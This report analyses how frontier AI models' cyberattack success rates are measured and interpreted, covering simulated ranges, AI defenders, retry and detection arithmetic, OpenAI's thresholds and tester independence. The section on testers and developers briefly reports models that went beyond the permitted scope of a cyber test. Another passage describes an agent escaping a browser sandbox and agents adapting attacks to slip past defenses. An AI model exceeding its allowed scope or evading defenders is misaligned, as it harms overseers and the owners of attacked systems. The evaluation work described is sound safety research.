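Agreement between testers on a ranking means more when the ranking covers more models. Two testers with purely random results would still put two models in the same order half the time. They would agree on the full order of three models one time in six, and of four models one time in 24. The order is unreliable for models whose results are within the margin of error.

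The gap between two models' scores is more informative than their ranking, but harder to transfer from one test to another, because a gap in percentage points depends on the test's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, a model with a 200-point lead succeeds 76% of the time on a task where the weaker model succeeds 50% of the time. On a much harder task, where the weaker model succeeds 2% of the time, the same lead gives the stronger model a 6% success rate. Gaps of 26 and 4 percentage points can therefore reflect the same difference in skill.

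Converting to odds helps with this but doesn't remove the other differences between tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 is equivalent to about 18 points on Irregular's scenarios and 388 on The Last Ones. With only ten attempts per model on the range and only two models in common, nobody can separate the effect of chance from that of the scenarios. Averaging the two results and reporting a lead of about 200 points would be a mistake.

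Testers could make these comparisons much easier by agreeing on a few reference models. If Irregular, AISI and CAISI each ran the same three or four models alongside every new one, readers could compare each new model's results with those of the same reference models, without seeing any private scenario. Opus 4.6 already served as a reference for GLM-5.2, though apparently not by design.

### Joint testing and shared standards

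The Kimi K3 assessment had precedents. NIST's list of the center's publications includes two joint pre-release model tests by the American and British institutes, from when both were called AI safety institutes. The list also includes measurement practices from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Another NIST document, AI 800-3, argues that testers should explicitly choose a statistical model for analyzing their results. This would help readers tell whether a margin of error covers only the tested scenarios or scenarios in general.

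These efforts address a problem that CAISI has acknowledged, that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". But the three bodies still have no common scenario set or agreed statistic for whole attacks. The Last Ones is the closest they have to a common scenario set, and of the three, only the two government institutes have published results from it.

CAISI's output has also changed since September 2026. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (November 8, 2026) reported that the center, by then called CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Congress had started asking in August why reports on the safety of some systems had stopped. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

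The center still publishes some guidance. On October 16, it joined the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in issuing practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that these include single-use infrastructure and strict lists of the network addresses an agent may reach. The practices don't cover scoring, but a tester that adopts them may have to restrict internet access and should then rerun an older model. On November 24, the center requested comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is the extra help a system gives a person.

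Neither document reports how well a particular model performs. NIST's list does have an undated entry on GLM-5.3 between the Kimi K3 assessment and the October practices, so CAISI may have published an assessment of that model in September. As of November 24, the list had no entry for GPT-6 Astra. The four models with their own entries in 2026 are all Chinese: DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. American models appear in CAISI's published cyber results mainly as points of comparison, so anyone comparing Irregular's figures for a new OpenAI or Anthropic model with a government test will usually have to rely on AISI.

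## What a success rate says about real attacks

A success rate from a simulated network is evidence about real networks only as far as the simulation resembles them. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI claimed less about real networks than a reader might infer from its result of "7 of 10".

### UK AISI's reading of its own result

According to OpenAI's July system card, AISI judged that the model can attack "at least small scale enterprise networks with weak security posture". A weak posture means no active defenses, very little monitoring and a slow response. AISI also assumed that the model is already inside the network and that someone has told it to attack. It added that its test networks are much simpler and smaller than those of real companies.

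These conditions matter because a completion rate covers only one part of a real attack:

chance of a successful attack = chance of getting in × chance of reaching the objective once inside × chance that nobody stops the attack in time

GPT-5.6 Sol's 70% on The Last Ones estimates its chance of completing an attack on one small network once it is inside. The test skips the step of getting in, and no attack is stopped because the range has no defenders. If an attacker had a 20% chance of getting in and defenders stopped half of the attacks, a 70% completion rate would give a 7% chance of success per attempt. That figure doesn't account for how often people would launch such attacks.

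Showing that a model can carry out an attack takes less evidence than showing that it can do so reliably. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones only once in 10 attempts, but that is enough to show that it can. The words "at least" in AISI's judgment matter because failing a test doesn't prove that a model can't carry out the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol never finished Doing Life, but three of its attempts came within two steps of the end, so it would be unwise to assume that a similarly hardened network is safe from it.

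Checking these rates against real attacks would be difficult. Someone would need to know how often real attempts fail, and many failed attempts probably go unnoticed.

### What changes when someone defends the network

AISI's ranges have no active defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* measured the effect of a defender by running an attacking agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 against the same networks with and without an AI defender. The defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%.

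The study used two networks on an open-source platform, with 60 minutes per attempt. It also used two more complex exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies simulated networks to military, government and business clients. In those exercises, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker. The defending model was either Claude Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model apparently from the company Alias Robotics.

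| Network | No defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 flags with one machine defended, 0 with all defended |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18–21 flags with one machine defended, 0 with all defended |
| Enterprise exercise | 11 of 13 machines | 6 machines against Claude Opus 4.6, 11 against alias2-mini |
| Military exercise | 16 machines | 0 machines against either defender |

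The 55% comes from the enterprise exercise, where the attacker took over 6 machines instead of 11. It still gained control of the domain, the system that manages the company's accounts, so this attempt would count as a success in a completion rate. The headline range also leaves out several of the study's results. With one machine defended, the attacker got 4 of 6 flags on the small network and about as many as before on the larger one, where ten web servers had the same flaw and protecting one left nine ways in.

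Success rates of zero need just as careful interpretation. On the 30-machine network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. A real company that did this would stop the attack but also shut down its own business. The study scored only flags and compromised machines, so cutting everyone off didn't hurt the defenders' score.

In the military exercise, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take 16 machines when there was no defender. It took none in the two defended runs, which the researchers ended after about seven hours and under five hours because the attacker had stopped making progress. Without a defender, it had taken only three machines in its first session, which lasted just over four hours. Some of the drop from 16 to zero may therefore reflect the shorter runs. This is especially likely for the run defended by alias2-mini,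 which put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the ones it was meant to protect.

Chance is another problem, because the study reports only one run for each defender in each exercise. In the enterprise exercise, the attacker reached 11 machines in the better of two undefended sessions. It reached 6 in the other, the same number as when Claude Opus 4.6 was defending, though crashed workstations had held it back. The time to complete the attack is better evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 helped, since it rose from about 4 hours to 12.

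Six of the nine researchers work for Alias Robotics and the other three for CYBER RANGES. They argue that ranges without defenders are becoming too easy and that a small model can be a competent defender. Both companies could profit if customers agree. Alias Robotics offers its range benchmarks only to paying subscribers, according to its product page, *Cyber Ranges*. To their credit, the researchers also published unfavorable results for alias2-mini, including a run in which it locked itself out of its own machine.

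The study is good evidence that a defender can slow or stop an attack that would otherwise succeed, but it doesn't show how many points to subtract from a published success rate. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) also reports that agents can modify their attacks to get past the defenses on a machine, but leave warning signs when defenders put them under pressure. A company that watches for those signs is therefore harder to attack than a range where no one does.

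### Repeated attempts and detection

Simulations can also understate the danger. Testers cap the token budget, and on The Last Ones some models were still improving near the cap of 100 million tokens. Tests of autonomous attacks also leave out the help a human attacker can give. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI notes that people who search for flaws with an agent normally suggest ideas and steer it away from dead ends.

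An attacker also needs only one success. GPT-5.6 Sol's ten failures at Doing Life are compatible with a true completion rate of 5%. At that rate, an attacker who could start over each time would have a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. AISI estimated that each attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $85, and at that price 50 attempts would cost $4,250.

This calculation works for one network but not for an average over several. Applied to Irregular's 28% average for GPT-5.6 Sol, it would give a 96% chance of success within ten attempts. In the invented benchmark with the same average, an agent given ten more attempts at each scenario would succeed at least once on about 59% of them. More attempts could never raise that figure above 64%, because the agent has no chance on four of the 11 scenarios.

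Detection changes the arithmetic more drastically. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* is the chance that defenders respond to a failed attempt by shutting the attacker out for good, then

chance of success within *k* attempts = *p* × (1 − *r*^*k*) / (1 − *r*), where *r* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

Here *r* is the chance that an attempt fails but the attacker can try again. With *p* at 5%, the results are:

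| Chance of being shut out after a failure | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 5% | 33% | 34% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 5% | 6% | 6% |

If the attacker has even a 10% risk of being shut out after each failure, its overall chance of success stays below 35%, however many attempts it plans. Defenders who can interrupt an attempt halfway would also lower *p*.

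Detecting an attacker doesn't guarantee that a defender will stop it. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, alias2-mini noticed suspicious connections in the enterprise exercise after about 20 minutes but still lost 11 machines. Claude Opus 4.6 took 32 minutes to detect the attacker in the military exercise, but shut it out 16 minutes later and lost no machines.

A model that succeeds on its first try gives defenders fewer chances to notice it. OpenAI gives this as one reason it scores CVE-Bench by single attempts, since some detection systems look for large-scale attempts.

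The formula also assumes that the attacker cares about one particular target. A criminal who tries 1,000 similar companies once each, with a 5% chance at each, can expect about 50 successes. Being shut out of one company doesn't matter much to this attacker unless the companies warn each other.

Whether a published rate is too high or too low depends mainly on the target. The success rate for an attacker who is already inside may well be too low for a small company that nobody is monitoring, but it's probably too high for a company with a competent security team.

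### FrontierCyber as an alternative to simulation

The builder of a simulated network decides how weak it is. Irregular built FrontierCyber to avoid this by testing agents on real phones, databases, browsers and other products. Each challenge fixes the system, the objective (such as reading the messages on a phone) and the starting position, which includes the agent's tools, information and budget. Irregular keeps racks of physical devices and resets them so that every run starts from the same state.

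A hidden flag or other marker shows whether the agent has reached the objective. Some challenges use an old version of a product with a known flaw, and Irregular labels these separately because they test whether the agent can exploit a flaw rather than discover one.

The challenges have no planted flaws or planned solutions, so Irregular has to predict how hard each one is. It considers the programming language, how closely security experts have examined the code, the agent's starting privileges and the number of steps an attack would probably need. For a phone or router, it scores the most similar software, then adjusts for the access route, the objective and the device's settings. It sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite.

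The Easy, Medium and Hard groups only roughly predict difficulty. In September 2026, Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium ones and 39% of Hard ones, so it did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol had solved an Elite challenge by then, but there were only seven, and zero successes in seven is compatible with a true success rate of up to 35%. Irregular ran 12 Elite challenges with GPT-5.5 in its July comparison and hasn't explained why the number fell. It revises its difficulty estimates after models have run, so a solved challenge could in principle move from Elite to Hard. If that happened, "no Elite challenge solved" would be true partly because solved challenges had been relabeled. Irregular describes the September groups as predicted difficulty, which suggests that it didn't happen, but publishing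 the original labels would show whether it did.

The main advantage over scenarios is that the target is real, so there is no need to argue that a success is realistic. Irregular can also detect some partial successes. For example, it installs an app with a distinctive name on a phone. If that name appears in the reasoning of a model that should be confined to the browser, the model has probably found a way past the browser's limits.

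But FrontierCyber gives up several things that scenarios offer:

- Most of the challenges that Irregular describes involve a single product or device, so they don't test whether an agent can use a break-in to take over an organization. Irregular plans to add larger networks.
- A failure is hard to interpret, because a challenge may have no solution.
- Results age quickly. Once a flaw becomes public, the same challenge no longer tests discovery. Irregular says a June run and a September run aren't comparable even if they use the same snapshot, its term for a fixed version of the benchmark.

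FrontierCyber doesn't solve the problem of missing defenders either, because Irregular mentions a requirement to avoid alerts only as a possible extension. Turning off a protection, as Irregular did with the browser sandbox, can also make a real product easier to attack. Product tests are best read together with network tests, since the first show whether an agent can break into a product and the second show whether it can carry an attack through a network.

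### How OpenAI uses the figures

OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model meets the High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.

A model is Critical if it can do either of two things without human guidance. The first is to find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for a wide range of hardened critical systems in actual use (a zero-day is a flaw unknown to the product's maker). The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of complete attacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

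The July card assigns the evidence on GPT-5.6 to these thresholds as follows:

| Test | Who ran it | Threshold it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Internal capture the flag and CVE-Bench | OpenAI | High |
| VulnLMP, a long search for flaws in widely used software | OpenAI | Critical |
| ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-Bench Pro | OpenAI | None |
| CyScenarioBench, FrontierCyber and Atomic Challenges | Irregular | None |
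| Cyber ranges and expert-level tasks | AISI | None |

All three GPT-5.6 models exceeded the High threshold on the internal capture-the-flag test, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7%. On VulnLMP, Sol found credible flaws over several days but produced no complete exploit, which OpenAI counted as evidence that it had not reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI set no pass mark for Irregular's 28% or AISI's 7 of 10, and those figures were at most supporting evidence.

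OpenAI reached its decision on GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical capability, citing internal evaluations and expert assessments. It made the designation on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026), which cites its benchmark results and its experts' findings but no success rate from an external tester.

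According to the system card, OpenAI's staff supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but couldn't give it ideas. Astra first broke out of a browser's sandbox after 29 hours, on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Astra then took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

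The card includes Irregular's 59% average for Astra, again without a pass mark. It also gives a September count that Irregular left out of its own post: GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 of 10 scenarios at least once.

Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to count against the Critical designation. OpenAI and Irregular may define "hardened" differently, or their test conditions may explain the different results. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents (additional agents working under the main one), while Irregular tested it without public internet access and hasn't published its token budget. Either way, a reader who relied only on Irregular's result would have underestimated what the model could do.

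There are good reasons not to use an average success rate as a pass mark. Irregular's set of scenarios changed between July and September, and a model's success rate on weakly defended networks isn't enough to tell whether it could breach hardened ones. But without a rule, a developer can dismiss an awkward result after seeing it. A better rule might be to choose a fixed set of hardened scenarios in advance and require stronger safeguards if a model completes any of them even once.

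### Who pays, who grants access and who approves publication

An external tester doesn't develop the model it tests, but it may still depend on the developer. For a closed model, the developer decides who gets early access, which checkpoint they get and which safeguards are off. For example, OpenAI gave AISI early access to GPT-5.6 Sol under an ongoing partnership. A tester that wants to test the next model early has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

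AISI gets its money from the British government, so its budget doesn't depend on the companies it tests. Irregular's independence is less clear. In its posts on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, Irregular says it "worked with OpenAI" and praises the company's commitment to testing. It doesn't say in the Astra post who paid for the work or whether OpenAI could ask for changes. Irregular did conclude that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but this is only weak evidence of independence, because OpenAI had already called the model Critical.

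SpecterOps, which built ranges for AISI, sells similar ones and displays AISI's thanks on its sales page. It therefore has a reason to present its ranges as realistic, but no obvious reason to favor one model over another.

METR has been much more open about who controls publication. Its test of GPT-5.6 Sol covered software tasks rather than cyberattacks, but it raised the same issue. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. Both sides informally understood that the review was for confidential information, not for conclusions about risk, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. METR could freely publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI could legally block conclusions that relied on private information. METR therefore warns that its evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust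 formal oversight".

Developers can also influence how testers work. In August 2026, AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another company had gone beyond the permitted scope of a cyber test. OpenAI later said it would bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other AI companies to improve safety practices for such tests, while preserving rigorous independent evaluation. Safer testing is a reasonable goal, but the arrangement gives companies a say in how others test their models.

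Readers could judge this more easily if every tester published a statement like METR's and also disclosed who funds it. Open-weight models allow a partial check, because testers can download them and publish results without the developer's permission.
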